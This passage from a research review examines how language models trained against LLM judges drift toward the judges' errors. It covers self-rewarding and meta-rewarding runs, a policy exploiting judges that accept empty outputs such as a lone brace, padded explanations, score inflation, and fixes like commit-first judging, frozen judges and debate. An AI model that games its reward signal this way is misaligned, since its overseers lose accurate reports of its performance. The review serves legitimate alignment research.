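Both answers in a pair come from the current policy, so the opponent changes as the policy does. Because the judge scores each answer separately, this change could affect only the speed of the drift. The loop also yields fewer training pairs as the judge accepts more answers, since a pair needs one accepted and one rejected answer. If every answer had the same chance of acceptance, 73 percent of questions would yield a pair at the starting acceptance rate of 0.716, but only 23 percent would at 0.938. A pairwise judge could still pick a winner between two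 answers that this judge accepts, so training would not stall in the same way.

### Did the answers change, or only the judge?

Zhou repeated the training with known correct answers in place of the judge's verdicts. Accuracy rose by 0.03, and the inflated acceptance did not appear. The inflation therefore came from optimizing against the judge, not from running DPO on the model's own answers.

Another possibility is that the model became a more lenient judge, since training changes the network that also judges. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) reports that models inflate their grades when those grades set their own reward, without a matching gain in accuracy. To separate the two effects, Zhou showed the policy's answers to judges that took no part in training. Llama-3.1-8B accepted 48 percent of the wrong answers the policy gave before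 training and 57 percent of those it gave after. Gemma-3-12B accepted 76 percent and 92 percent. The answers themselves had therefore become more convincing, although Llama's rise of nine points is modest.

After training, all three judges (Qwen, Llama and Gemma) accepted the answers to 255 test questions for which at least one judge had not accepted the earlier answer. For 117 of these, none had accepted the earlier answer. Zhou concludes that self-play built a blind spot that the model families share. Some of these changes would happen by chance whenever a model answers the same questions again, so the rising acceptance rates are better evidence than the count.

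Zhou also trained the Qwen policy against a Llama judge, which is closer to the case of a fixed outside judge. After training, the judge's acceptance rate exceeded the policy's accuracy by 0.40. Zhou treats this as a failed defence, but it is weak evidence of drift because Llama already accepted 48 percent of the untrained policy's wrong answers, which is enough to produce a difference of up to 0.38 without any training.

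### Three judges that must all agree

A stricter panel accepts an answer only if the Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges all accept it. This panel still accepted 55 percent of the self-trained policy's wrong answers in one run and an average of 65 percent over three runs. In the run with the 55 percent rate, the strictest judge alone accepted 57 percent, so requiring the other two to agree lowered the rate by only 2 percentage points.

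Shared errors explain only part of this. If the three judges had erred independently at their individual rates, the panel would still have accepted 47 percent. But other research suggests that judges often share errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) finds that nine judges from seven model families carry about as much information as two independent ones when they decide whether one sentence follows from another. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) finds that ten judges are equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and that changing the model family, the prompt style or the training seed does not remove the shared errors.

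When Zhou used the panel's verdict as the training reward, the share of wrong answers the panel accepted rose from 41 to 73 percent, while accuracy did not change. The share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which was not on the panel, rose from 56 to 85 percent. This is the clearest sign in Zhou's work that the policy drifts toward the errors of judges other than itself. By contrast, *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* reports more stable training and better reasoning with an ensemble, but its method also chooses training examples by how much the models disagree and adjusts how it turns their outputs into rewards.

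### Where the drift was weak or absent

The effect was weak or absent with Llama-3.1-8B as the policy, on TruthfulQA (a set of questions that invite common misconceptions), and when the model reasoned step by step before answering. Zhou tested step-by-step reasoning with only one seed.

That exception matters because the main experiments suppressed reasoning. A 4-billion-parameter model got only 21 percent of grade-school problems right because it had to return a short structured answer with its thinking mode turned off. The same model got 93 percent right when it acted as a judge and solved the problems itself. Few developers would suppress reasoning when training a model for mathematics, though a low success rate is normal on problems that are hard for the model.

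Zhou relates accuracy to risk through a bound:

acceptance − accuracy ≤ 1 − accuracy

The difference between acceptance and accuracy can reach 0.80 when accuracy is 20 percent, but only 0.07 when accuracy is 93 percent. Zhou calls this bound falsifiable and uses it to predict which settings are exposed. But the bound holds because acceptance cannot exceed 1, so no experiment could contradict it. It limits the share of errors that can be accepted but does not predict whether training will reach that limit.

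Zhou's runs with Gemma-3-12B illustrate the difference. All five seeds had the same bound and began with an accuracy of 0.24 and an acceptance rate of about 0.65. Accuracy barely changed in any of them, but acceptance rose to between 0.81 and 0.86 in three and ended at 0.60 and 0.64 in the other two.

The answers also grew longer in the three runs that drifted. The share that hit the length limit rose from 14 percent to between 40 and 44 percent, compared with 12 and 23 percent in the other two runs. Some of the accepted errors may therefore be unfinished answers rather than convincing wrong solutions.

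Zhou's work is a single-author preprint, and each run used at most a few hundred training questions. Its main result needs support from experiments that let the policy reason and keep the judge separate.

### Frozen judges and worked solutions

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) used Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters as policies, fine-tuned on 2,000 worked GSM8K solutions so that they wrote out their steps. A separate, frozen judge model read each problem and solution without seeing the correct answer. The reward depended on how strongly the judge leaned toward "Yes" or "No". Training used GRPO with eight solutions per problem.

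The table shows some of the results after 150 steps on 200 held-out problems, with the policy always choosing its most likely next token. The last row is a control that rewarded correct answers directly.

| Judge | Policy | Accuracy, before → after | Acceptance, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.5B | 0.33 → 0.02 | 0.62 → 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.5B | 0.33 → 0.09 | 0.68 → 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.5B | 0.33 → 0.30 | 0.60 → 0.88 |
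| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5B | 0.61 → 0.43 | 0.78 → 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.5B | 0.61 → 0.59 | 0.69 → 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.5B | 0.61 → 0.61 | 0.66 → 0.78 |
| Correct answers | 1.5B | 0.61 → 0.65 | None |

Acceptance rose in all 11 combinations of judge and policy where Wang recorded it, but average accuracy never rose by more than 0.04, and with the weakest judges accuracy collapsed. The policy and judge were separate and the policy showed its reasoning, so the effect doesn't require a changing judge or suppressed reasoning.

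In the control, rewarding correct answers raised the 1.5B policy's accuracy by 0.054 on a larger set of 500 problems, so the judge caused that policy's lack of progress. The 0.5B policy gained only 0.022, which is within the margin of error, so its flat accuracy may just mean that the training was too short to teach it anything.

Accuracy on the training samples would have been misleading. For the 1.5B policy with the 3B judge, it rose from 0.51 to a peak of 0.74. Wang traced most of this kind of rise to the policy giving its most common answer more often, which makes random samples more accurate without making the most common answer any more accurate.

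The accepted errors were mostly ordinary mistakes in fluent solutions. In one problem, three people draw 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The policy worked out each number correctly but added them up to 31 instead of 41, and the 7B judge accepted the solution. Of 220 accepted answers that Wang had examined, 127 first went wrong in the plan, such as a missing step, and 54 in the arithmetic.

Larger judges from the same family were harder to fool, but size was a poor predictor across families. On a scale where 0 is the judge's original false-positive rate and 1 means it accepts every wrong answer, the 0.5B policy reached 0.37 with the 7B Qwen judge, 0.67 with the 8B Llama judge and 0.85 with the 7B OLMo judge.

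Errors also carried over less to other judges than they did in Zhou's experiments. On the same scale, wrong answers that fooled the 1.5B Qwen judge scored 0.05 or below with Llama-3.2-3B, and those that fooled the larger Qwen judges scored between 0.07 and 0.36. The figures for the larger judges include some correct answers that were counted as wrong because the answer checker misread them.

Wang's paper also has a single author, and its experiment used two to four seeds for each combination. An AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, ran all the computations under Wang's direction. As in Zhou's work, the judge scored solutions one at a time, so the experiment is evidence of drift toward a fixed judge's errors but does not test whether pairwise comparison would change the outcome.

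### Which error spreads

In the earlier worked examples, an error could spread only if the policy sometimes produced it and the judge favoured it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tested whether these two factors, measured before training, predict what a policy will exploit. The judges compared each answer with the correct one, but they still sometimes accepted empty responses, such as a lone opening brace or the words "Thought process:".

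Before each run, Lyu and colleagues measured how often the starting policy produced each of 14 such patterns and how often the judge wrongly accepted it, then multiplied the two rates. Of the 36 main runs with GRPO, 12 ended with the policy exploiting the judge. The pattern with the highest product took hold first in all 12, whereas the pattern the judge wrongly accepted most often did in only six.

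The policy was unlikely to find these patterns by itself. Only 19 of 174,760 responses from the original model contained one, so Lyu and colleagues planted the patterns in the model's fine-tuning data. Without planting, they saw no exploitation in 300 steps. The experiment shows which of several available errors spreads first, but it provides much less evidence about how a policy discovers one.

In some runs, a second pattern with a higher false-positive rate later replaced the first. Early on, nearly any accepted pattern earns more than its group's average, so GRPO reinforces it. Once every response in the group uses the first pattern, only a pattern that the judge accepts even more often can beat the average. E overtakes A in the first worked example for a similar reason.

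Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, which the original model solved once or twice in eight attempts. On easier problems, most attempts in the group are correct and accepted anyway, so an accepted exploit gets little extra reward. Zhou's models, with an accuracy of about 20 percent, were also in the range where a group contains the fewest correct attempts to offset accepted errors.

A judge can become more accurate overall and still make an error that policies learn to exploit. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) describes a small judge whose precision and recall improved after fine-tuning, yet in one experiment, training a policy with it lowered accuracy from 58.7 to 55.5 percent. When Lyu and colleagues tested the same judge, it accepted the lone brace on 63 percent of problems, up from 13 percent before fine-tuning. Policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs on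 hard problems and the original judge in one.

Some inaccurate judges do not harm training. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain why an access-control program allowed or blocked a request. They could compute exactly which features of the request decided the outcome, so they could score the true quality of every explanation.

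One faulty checker gave credit for naming enough features to settle the decision and did not penalize irrelevant ones. The model learned to pad its explanations, citing eight features in one case where three were enough. The checker's score reached 0.94 while true quality fell from 0.73 to 0.67. Training on the exact score instead raised quality to 0.87. Replacing part of the exact scoring with a language model did no harm, because the language model still ranked the explanations in nearly the right order.

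### Making the judge answer first

Zhou's proposed repair requires the judge to write down its own answer first and to accept the policy's answer only if the two match. This reduced the false-positive rate to 0.012, compared with 0.719 when the judge was only told to solve the problem itself and to reject when uncertain. The judge could see the policy's answer in both cases.

These two figures come from the sample of 128 questions, where 0.012 corresponds to about one wrong answer. Zhou also tested a version that hides the policy's answer until the judge has finished. On the full test set, this version accepted about 1 percent of wrong answers and 97 percent of correct ones.

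The method works because a wrong answer can pass only if the judge makes the same mistake. If the judge's answer does not depend on what the policy wrote, the false-positive rate cannot exceed the judge's own error rate on those questions, which was about 0.07. Unlike the bound on acceptance, this bound can be violated, and a false-positive rate of 0.719 is ten times too high for a judge that works independently. Instructing the judge to solve the problem was evidently not enough to make it do so.

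Used as the training reward, the hidden-answer judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers over three seeds, while the ordinary judge's false-positive rate rose to 0.89 on the same questions. The hidden-answer judge prevented the drift, but the policy's accuracy in mathematics stayed roughly flat.

Part of the benefit probably comes from letting the judge generate more reasoning. In the Gemma experiments, the judge that solved the problem had reasoning turned on and a limit of 2,048 tokens, whereas the ordinary judge had a limit of 256. A fairer comparison would give both judges the same token limit.

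The repair also requires a judge that can solve the task. Zhou tested this without training on 120 programming problems, sampling 16 programs for each and keeping the one the judge rated highest. With an 8-billion-parameter judge, the acceptance rate of the chosen programs exceeded their true success rate by 0.378, and having the judge answer first reduced this gap to 0.227. With a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, answering first increased the gap from 0.588 to 0.637.

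Finally, the repair requires an answer to match, such as the number that good solutions to a GSM8K problem all end in. Two good summaries of a post can have hardly a sentence in common. Zhou leaves open-ended writing for future work, so the repair doesn't yet apply to the summaries and conversations that people usually train pairwise judges on.

*Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (Gozel, 2026) tested the repair on four small Python tasks. One model wrote 96 programs per run in batches of eight, and the best two so far seeded each new batch. Half of a program's score came from visible tests and half from a judge, Claude Opus 4.8. Hidden tests measured whether the program was correct. No model's weights changed, so this is selection rather than training.

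One task was to merge overlapping or touching intervals of numbers. The ordinary judge gave high scores to programs that also merged 1–2 with 3–4, which do not touch, and in one verdict it cited the faulty line as a reason for full marks. In two runs, 90 and 93 of the 96 programs scored well but failed the hidden tests. When the judge had to solve the task first, its solution was correct and those numbers fell to zero in both runs.

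On a second task, converting written durations to numbers, the judge's own program was wrong. Making the judge answer first increased the number of highly scored failures from 37 and 41 to 50 and 75. In one of the runs, the programs settled at exactly the same hidden-test score as the judge's program. The fix had replaced one set of errors that the judge missed with another, made up of its own mistakes. The remaining two tasks were too easy to show any effect. Gozel tested only one judge family and is founding a company that assesses automated evaluators.

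A larger judge was not always safer. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, solved the interval task in all three attempts, while Opus 4.8 solved it in only one of three. Under ordinary judging, only 4 of 96 programs fooled Haiku. Gozel therefore suggests having the judge attempt a sample of the tasks before relying on it. This check took twelve calls per judge and cost pennies.

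## What changes when the judge is the policy itself and learns with it?

The model in Zhou's main experiment judged its own answers and came to accept nearly all of them, right or wrong. Unlike an outside judge, a judge that shares weights with the policy tends to make the same mistakes as the policy, so it is likely to miss the policy's errors. Its verdicts can also shift in every round, because each update to the policy also updates the judge, which may then miss more or fewer errors than before.

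A judge that is a frozen copy of the starting model has only the first effect, so comparing it with a live judge shows what the second effect adds.

### The same mistakes in both roles

Suppose a policy answers 20 percent of questions wrongly, and a judge misses an error whenever it would get the question wrong itself. If the judge also gets 20 percent of questions wrong, but independently of the policy, it misses errors in 4 percent of all answers. If both get the same questions wrong, it misses errors in 20 percent.

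Lyu and colleagues predicted which error would spread by multiplying how often a policy produces it by how often the judge accepts it. When the policy and judge share weights, that product is higher for the model's habitual mistakes. The errors a model makes and the errors it accepts rarely overlap completely, though, because a network can do much better in one role than in the other, as Zhou's model did when it could reason as a judge.

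*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) includes an extreme case, in which the judge knows nothing beyond what the policy already prefers. A response's reward is the logarithm of its probability under the current policy. An exact update then gives

next(y) ∝ current(y)²

If a model starts with a probability of 0.6 on the right answer and 0.4 on a single wrong one, the right answer's probability rises to 0.69, 0.84 and 0.96 over three rounds. If the wrong answer starts at 0.6, its probability rises the same way. With two possible answers, this kind of training removes the errors a model makes less than half the time and reinforces those it makes more often than that. A prompted judge can do better, because examining a response may draw on knowledge the model did not use when writing it.

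### The first self-rewarding runs

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) hoped that the model's judging would improve along with its writing. In iteration 1, they fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on human-written responses and on examples of judging that agreed with human rankings. In each of the next two iterations, the model wrote four responses to each prompt and scored every response three times. Under the judge prompt, a response could earn up to five points, one each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. The highest- and lowest-scoring responses became a training pair for DPO.

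Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, argued that the policy would soon stop improving unless the judge trained too. They first fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on judging examples and used the same five-point prompt. The model also had a third role as "meta-judge", in which it compared two of its own judgments of the same response and learned from the one it preferred. They trained the judge in the first two of four iterations and only the policy in the last two.

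To limit response length, Wu, Yuan and colleagues chose the shortest of the responses that scored near the top and rejected the longest of those that scored near the bottom. They also ran self-rewarding training with this length control but without the meta-judge. The table gives win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0. For the Llama-3 runs, the starting point is the model after fine-tuning on judging.

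| Run | Measure | Start | Iteration 1 | Iteration 2 | Iteration 3 | Iteration 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rewarding, Llama 2 70B | Raw win rate (%) | – | 9.9 | 15.4 | 20.4 | – |
| | Mean length | – | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 | – |
| Self-rewarding with length control, Llama-3-8B | Corrected win rate (%) | 25.5 | 26.9 | 30.4 | 34.9 | 35.5 |
| | Raw win rate (%) | 25.1 | 27.1 | 29.8 | 34.6 | 35.4 |
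| | Mean length | 1,943 | 1,983 | 1,940 | 1,967 | 2,005 |
| Meta-rewarding, Llama-3-8B | Corrected win rate (%) | 25.5 | 27.9 | 32.7 | 35.5 | 39.4 |
| | Raw win rate (%) | 25.1 | 27.6 | 33.3 | 37.2 | 39.5 |
| | Mean length | 1,943 | 1,949 | 2,001 | 2,064 | 2,003 |

In Yuan and colleagues' run, the win rate doubled while responses grew to 2.3 times their original length. Without a length correction, it is impossible to say how much of the gain came from length, though the researchers acknowledge that it may have contributed. They also favoured the later versions in their own blind comparison on 50 prompts.

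"Self-Rewarding Language Models" gives encouraging but limited evidence that the model became a better judge. The model's agreement with human rankings rose from 78.7 percent to 80.4 and then 81.7. But those rankings covered responses from Open Assistant, an existing dataset, and none of the long responses that the model had begun to write. It could have become better at judging the Open Assistant responses while getting worse at judging its own.

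Over the same iterations, accuracy fell from 60.3 to 57.7 percent on GSM8K and from 57.5 to 53.1 percent on the science questions of ARC-Challenge, two tests with known answers. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, did not change. Yuan and colleagues suggest that their training prompts had little to do with the skills that declined. That may be right, and the judge's errors could also be responsible, but only two of the three iterations involved any self-judging. They call their results preliminary and leave open whether reward hacking can happen in this setup.

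In the meta-rewarding run, Wu, Yuan and colleagues had each version of the judge score the same set of responses from the original model. The average score rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5 in two iterations. The meta-judge contributed to this rise by favoring higher scores. When two judgments gave different scores, it chose the higher one 63 percent of the time in the first iteration and 98 percent in the second. When the scores were equal, it chose the judgment presented first 48 percent of the time in the first iteration and 88 percent in the second. Wu, Yuan and colleagues report that the persisting position bias hindered further improvement in the third iteration.

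Training the judge still seems to have helped the policy, which finished four points ahead of the version without judge training. It is less clear that the judge improved. Each final model picked the best and worst of several responses written by the original model, and GPT-4 agreed with the choices 64.5 percent of the time for the model with judge training and 64.4 percent for the model without. Agreement with human rankings rose at first, but the gain did not last. Wu, Yuan and colleagues attribute the loss to growing differences between the model's responses and human ones.

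Inflated scores don't necessarily cause drift, because adding the same bonus to every response doesn't change which one wins. But when scores approach the top of a five-point scale, the judge has little room left to separate good responses from better ones. A pairwise judge has no such ceiling, but its average verdict on the policy's own responses is always one half, so that average can't serve as a warning the way rising scores can.

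### A judge without a prompt

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, dispensed with the judge prompt. Their method, DICE, starts from a model that has already gone through DPO and scores a response by

β × log(π(y)/ref(y))

The judge gives a response a high score when the previous round of training made that response much more likely. It therefore favors whatever that round reinforced, including length. Without a correction for length, the responses it preferred were on average 1,031 characters longer than the ones it rejected.

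Chen, Liu and colleagues subtracted a penalty proportional to length from each response's score, chosen to make winners and losers about equally long. This cut the average difference in length to 21 characters. They also mixed in human preference pairs from the original DPO training, because they expected the model to forget what it had learned if it relied on its own scores alone. As a result, some of the training labels do not come from the current model.

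Two rounds raised the corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 12.7 to 20.7 percent for a Zephyr model and from 18.2 to 27.6 percent for a Llama-3 model. Chen, Liu and colleagues tuned one of their settings on the same benchmark, so these gains are probably somewhat inflated.

In one comparison run, they gave the Zephyr model further DPO training on the original preference data, with no self-judging. Its corrected win rate rose to 13.4 percent in the first round and fell to 5.0 percent in the second. Repeated training on a fixed dataset can evidently ruin a model too, so a collapse in a self-rewarding run does not have to come from the judge.

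### Freezing the judge

Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, compared live and frozen judges directly. They applied Yuan and colleagues' method for three iterations to questions that test whether a model answers safely. They used GPT-5's safety judgments as ground truth and tracked how often the model's own verdicts on its current answers agreed with them.

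The same recipe had opposite results in different models. Llama-3.1-8B's share of safe answers rose from 89.9 to 92.2 percent, and its agreement with GPT-5 rose from 84.8 to 91.1 percent. The smaller Llama-3.2-3B's share of safe answers fell from 88.6 to 45.4 percent, and its agreement with GPT-5 from 71.8 to 44.4 percent.

To test whether the judge's initial accuracy made the difference, Zhu and colleagues randomly reversed some of the larger model's correct verdicts. They also tried the opposite, correcting some of its wrong ones. The two values marked "about" follow from the share of verdicts they reversed.

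| Initial agreement with GPT-5 | Change in safe answers after three iterations (points) |
|---|---|
| Raised above 84.8% | up to +5.7 |
| 84.8% (unaltered) | +2.3 |
| 80.6% | +0.3 |
| about 76% | −6.1 |
| 72.1% | −13.3 |
| about 34% | −34.3 |
| 17.0% | −78.3 |

The first update lowered the score by only about half a point, to 72.1 percent. Over the next two iterations, the run with a live judge lost another 12.8 points, while a run with a frozen judge lost 0.1. Nearly all the loss therefore came from the judge changing along with the policy. The reversed verdicts were random, and random errors mostly just slow learning when the judge is fixed. But a live judge can learn from them and develop lasting errors of its own.

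Zhu and colleagues explain this with the gradients of two losses, one for answering and one for judging. An update with step size η that follows the answering gradient g changes the judging loss by approximately

−η × ⟨∇L(judging), g⟩

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which is positive when the two gradients point in broadly similar directions. Zhu and colleagues found that it is generally positive when the labels are good, so learning to answer also improves the judge. If bad labels turn the answering gradient far enough to make the inner product negative, learning to answer makes the judge worse, and that judge then labels the next round. Their proof covers one small step at a time, and they leave open whether repeated steps must lead to collapse.

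Freezing a judge that starts out good gives up some improvement. With unaltered verdicts, about 91.5 percent of answers were safe under the frozen judge, compared with 92.2 percent under the live one, and the frozen judge's agreement with GPT-5 stayed at 84.8 percent. For this model, the live judge's advantage in a good run was much smaller than the loss it caused in a bad one.

Agreement with GPT-5 can be a misleading measure of the judge. Because 89.9 percent of the starting answers were safe, a judge that approved everything would have agreed with GPT-5 more often than the actual judge did. Agreement can also fall because the policy writes worse answers, even if the judge is no less discerning. In the collapsed Llama-3.2-3B run, agreement and the share of safe answers ended only a percentage point apart, which happens when a judge approves nearly everything or when only about half of its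 rejections are correct. The false-positive rate would distinguish the two cases.

Zhu and colleagues' threshold of roughly 80 percent applies to one model and one task. A toy calculation illustrates why short runs near such a threshold reveal so little. Let f be the share of verdicts that are correct, and suppose a wrong verdict harms the judge three times as much as a right one helps it. In each round, the log odds of a correct verdict change by

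0.5 × [f − 3 × (1 − f)]

With these invented constants, the break-even point is f = 0.75. A judge that starts at 0.76 rises to 0.78 after three rounds and 0.90 after ten. One that starts at 0.74 falls to 0.72 after three rounds and 0.38 after ten. Few evaluations would detect the drop to 0.72, and most published self-rewarding runs stop at about the third round.

### Retraining the judge on labels it did not produce

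Developers can also retrain a judge to keep up with the policy. The meta-rewarding run trained it on the model's own preferences, which became more biased. In *J-Zero*, Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) instead used pairs of responses that they believed they could rank by how the responses were produced.

Chu and colleagues' method builds on games in which one player sets tasks for another. In Kuba, Gu and colleagues' *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025), a single model plays both roles. As Challenger, it writes requests meant to earn the Solver a low reward, and as Solver, it tries to earn a high one. The opponent therefore supplies the question, whereas in the preference game it supplies a competing answer. Chu and colleagues start both players from the same base model but train them as separate networks. The judge is a separate 8-billion-parameter reward model already trained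 on preference data.

After each round of play, the judge trains on equal numbers of two kinds of pairs:

- The Solver's answer to a task should beat the Challenger's answer to the same task, because only the Solver has trained to answer well.
- An answer assembled from solutions to smaller subtasks should beat the Solver's answer in a single attempt, because the subtasks are easier.

Claude Opus 4.8 checked these assumptions. It agreed with the first kind of label 88 percent of the time in iteration 1, falling to about 66 percent later, as the tasks became hard for both players. It agreed with the second kind only 21 percent of the time in iteration 1, because the early Solver could not handle the subtasks reliably, but more than half the time from iteration 4 and eventually 70 to 80 percent. By this standard, only about 55 percent of the judge's new labels were right in the first iteration,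 even though they did not depend on the judge's own decisions.

The table shows average scores for a Solver based on Qwen3-4B, at each method's best checkpoint. R-Zero, an earlier method, rewards answers that match the majority of the model's own samples. G-Zero, also an earlier method, uses hints from the Challenger to form preference pairs and has no judge. The first column of scores covers mathematics, general reasoning and checkable instructions, and the second covers open-ended requests, for which other language models graded the answers.

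| Method | Source of reward | Checkable tasks | Open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | None | 44.9 | 9.6 |
| R-Zero | Majority vote | 49.6 | 12.7 |
| G-Zero | Challenger's hints | 47.4 | 10.9 |
| J-Zero | Frozen judge | 52.7 | 16.4 |
| J-Zero | Adapting judge | 54.4 | 20.8 |

R-Zero and G-Zero peaked at iteration 2 and then declined. With the adapting judge, the Solver kept improving through iteration 10, gaining 9.47 points on checkable tasks and 11.23 on open-ended ones. The version with a frozen judge kept pace for three iterations and then levelled off.

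The judge also improved on RM-Bench, a separate test of reward models. Its accuracy on hard pairs, where the better response is written more plainly than the worse one, rose from 85.1 to 89.9 percent. On easy pairs, where the better response is also the more elaborate, it fell from 97.4 to 96.7 percent. A weaker preference for elaborate writing may explain part of the change. But the gain on hard pairs is much larger than the loss on easy ones, which is direct evidence that retraining can shrink a blind spot.

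The size of the benefit is uncertain. With a smaller frozen judge, Chu and colleagues got an open-ended score of 19.6, which is 3.2 points higher than with the larger frozen judge. Adapting the judge added 4.4 points with the larger judge and 2.8 with the smaller, about as much as switching judges did. With a Llama model as Solver, the whole method raised the overall score by only 1.1 points. Because this judge has its own weights, the experiment cannot show whether the same retraining would work for a model that judges itself.

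### What a peak at iteration 2 could mean

G-Zero has no judge, so its decline cannot be drift toward a judge's errors. R-Zero's decline could be similar to such drift, because if most of the model's samples contain the same mistake, the majority vote rewards it, as in the squared-probability example. Comparing the majority answers with the correct ones in each iteration would show whether confident errors were accumulating.

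If the training data were exhausted, the reward would be no less accurate, but it could tell responses apart on fewer tasks. Chu and colleagues propose this explanation for the frozen judge. They argue that its scores stopped separating good answers from bad once the Solver reached the judge's level. Measuring the spread of scores within each task would test this. If the judge were instead rewarding errors, its scores would keep rising while accuracy on checkable tasks fell. Chu and colleagues plot each method only up to its best checkpoint, so their curves cannot show what happened to the frozen-judge run afterwards.

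A third possibility is that the model loses diversity and gives nearly the same answer every time. This can leave accuracy on a single attempt unchanged while lowering the chance that at least one of, say, 16 attempts is right. Counting distinct solutions would reveal this too. The remedy depends on the cause, since new prompts may help when the data is exhausted but not when the judge is faulty.

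Games with a Challenger can also fail because of the tasks the Challenger sets. Chu and colleagues penalize repeated and malformed tasks because a Challenger rewarded only for difficulty might produce them. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a subtler failure, which can occur when the Challenger's reward is highest if the Solver succeeds at a particular rate. The Challenger may find a question that produces that rate whatever the Solver does, such as guessing the result of a weighted coin toss, and keep asking it. It then gets the maximum reward while the Solver learns nothing. Reading the tasks, or measuring whether practice on them improves the Solver, would expose this.

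### When a policy compares its own responses

Most of these judges score one response at a time, but the preference game needs comparisons. In *AudioRSI* (2026), a model that answers questions about audio compares its own lines of reasoning in pairs. The reward for each line of reasoning gives equal weight to its win rate against the others and a separate outcome reward. If the outcome reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, a line of reasoning with a wrong answer that wins every comparison gets the same total reward as one with a correct answer that loses them all. The outcome reward therefore limits the influence of the judge's errors but doesn't eliminate it.

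*Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) restricts the judge more tightly. A software agent compares two of its own attempts at a programming task and judges which shows better debugging and editing. It does this only when both attempts have passed all the tests, so it cannot rank a failed patch above a working one.

Every 10 training steps, the researchers compared the policy's verdicts on 200 pairs with those of Kimi K2.5, an outside model. Agreement was generally between 0.6 and 0.7 on macro F1, where 1 is perfect and guessing between two equally common verdicts scores about 0.5. Agreement fell somewhat late in training, although the agent's performance continued to improve.

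The slip may mean that the policy has become a worse judge, or that its attempts have become more alike and therefore harder to compare. To find out which, researchers could save the starting model and have it judge the same pairs from late in training. If its verdicts match Kimi K2.5's more often than the current policy's do, training has damaged the judge. If they don't, the pairs have probably become harder. As a second check, the current policy could judge pairs from the start of training, which have not changed. Both checks assume that Kimi K2.5 is right, so people would still need to judge a sample of the pairs to detect any error it shares with the policy.

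## Does an opponent that attacks the other's answer expose the judge's errors?

In the preference game, the opponent can only submit its own response and never sees the one it competes with, so being able to spot flaws in that response doesn't help it.

In debate, one copy of the model, the solver, writes an answer, and its opponent, another copy called the critic, argues that the answer is wrong. The judge reads both and decides whether the answer is correct. If the judge accepts the answer with probability r, the solver receives a reward of r and the critic receives 1 − r.

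The critic gains by persuading the judge to reject the other player's answer, and the obvious way to do that is to point out a real mistake. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) gives the standard argument for debate, that competition should lead models to find and explain subtle flaws that a person or a weaker model would miss, provided that they get better at refuting arguments as they get better at making them.

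The payoffs still add up to one, but the players now have different roles, as in matching pennies. A trick that raises the solver's reward lowers the critic's, and the critic cannot recover the loss by copying the trick. The solver's average score against its own copy is also no longer fixed at one half.

### Seeing the answer is not enough

Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, study a Stackelberg game, which lies between these two. A Leader writes a response, then a Follower reads it and writes another. Each player's payoff is the probability that the judge prefers its response. The aim is to train a Follower that can improve a given response. Pásztor and colleagues report that their Follower beat policies trained by ordinary RLHF and by Nash learning, while the Leader did about as well as the Nash policy.

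Reading the Leader's response first does not help the Follower expose the judge's errors. In the first worked example, the judge prefers E, the response that exploits its error, to A and to B nine times in ten. The Follower's best reply is E whatever the Leader writes, so the Leader wins with probability 0.1 if it writes A or B and 0.5 if it writes E. The Leader therefore writes E too. The Follower could use part of its reply to criticise the Leader's, but it is rewarded only for being preferred, and E already achieves that.

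### When a critic reverses the drift

A critic earns as much from a false objection that persuades the judge as from a true one. Debate therefore helps only if true objections move the judge more than false ones do. To see how much depends on this, compare a right answer with a wrong answer that fools the judge. Under the exact update rule, each round changes the logarithm of the right answer's odds against the wrong one by

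η × [r(right) − r(wrong)]

The table applies this with η = 1 and invented acceptance probabilities.

| Critic | r(right) | r(wrong) | Change in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.90 | −0.10 |
| Persuasive mainly when it has found a real flaw | 0.70 | 0.30 | +0.40 |
| Persuasive whatever it says | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.00 |

Without a critic, the solver drifts toward the wrong answer. The critic in the second row takes a few votes from the right answer, because some of its bluffs work, but it takes many more from the wrong answer, so the solver drifts toward the right one instead. The critic in the last row wins nearly every debate, so the solver learns nothing from those wins about which answer is better.

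### Debate on mathematics problems

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a model to debate on competition mathematics problems with known answers. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a language model's verdicts supply the reward. Training on the judge's verdicts never used the known answers, so they served as a hidden check.

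The policy was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed frozen. The judge could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself. The policy started slightly below that level but soon passed it, so for most of training a weaker model was supervising a stronger one. A single network played both solver and critic, and each role had reasoning that the judge could not read. The judge gave eight verdicts on every debate. The solver's reward was the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic received the rest.

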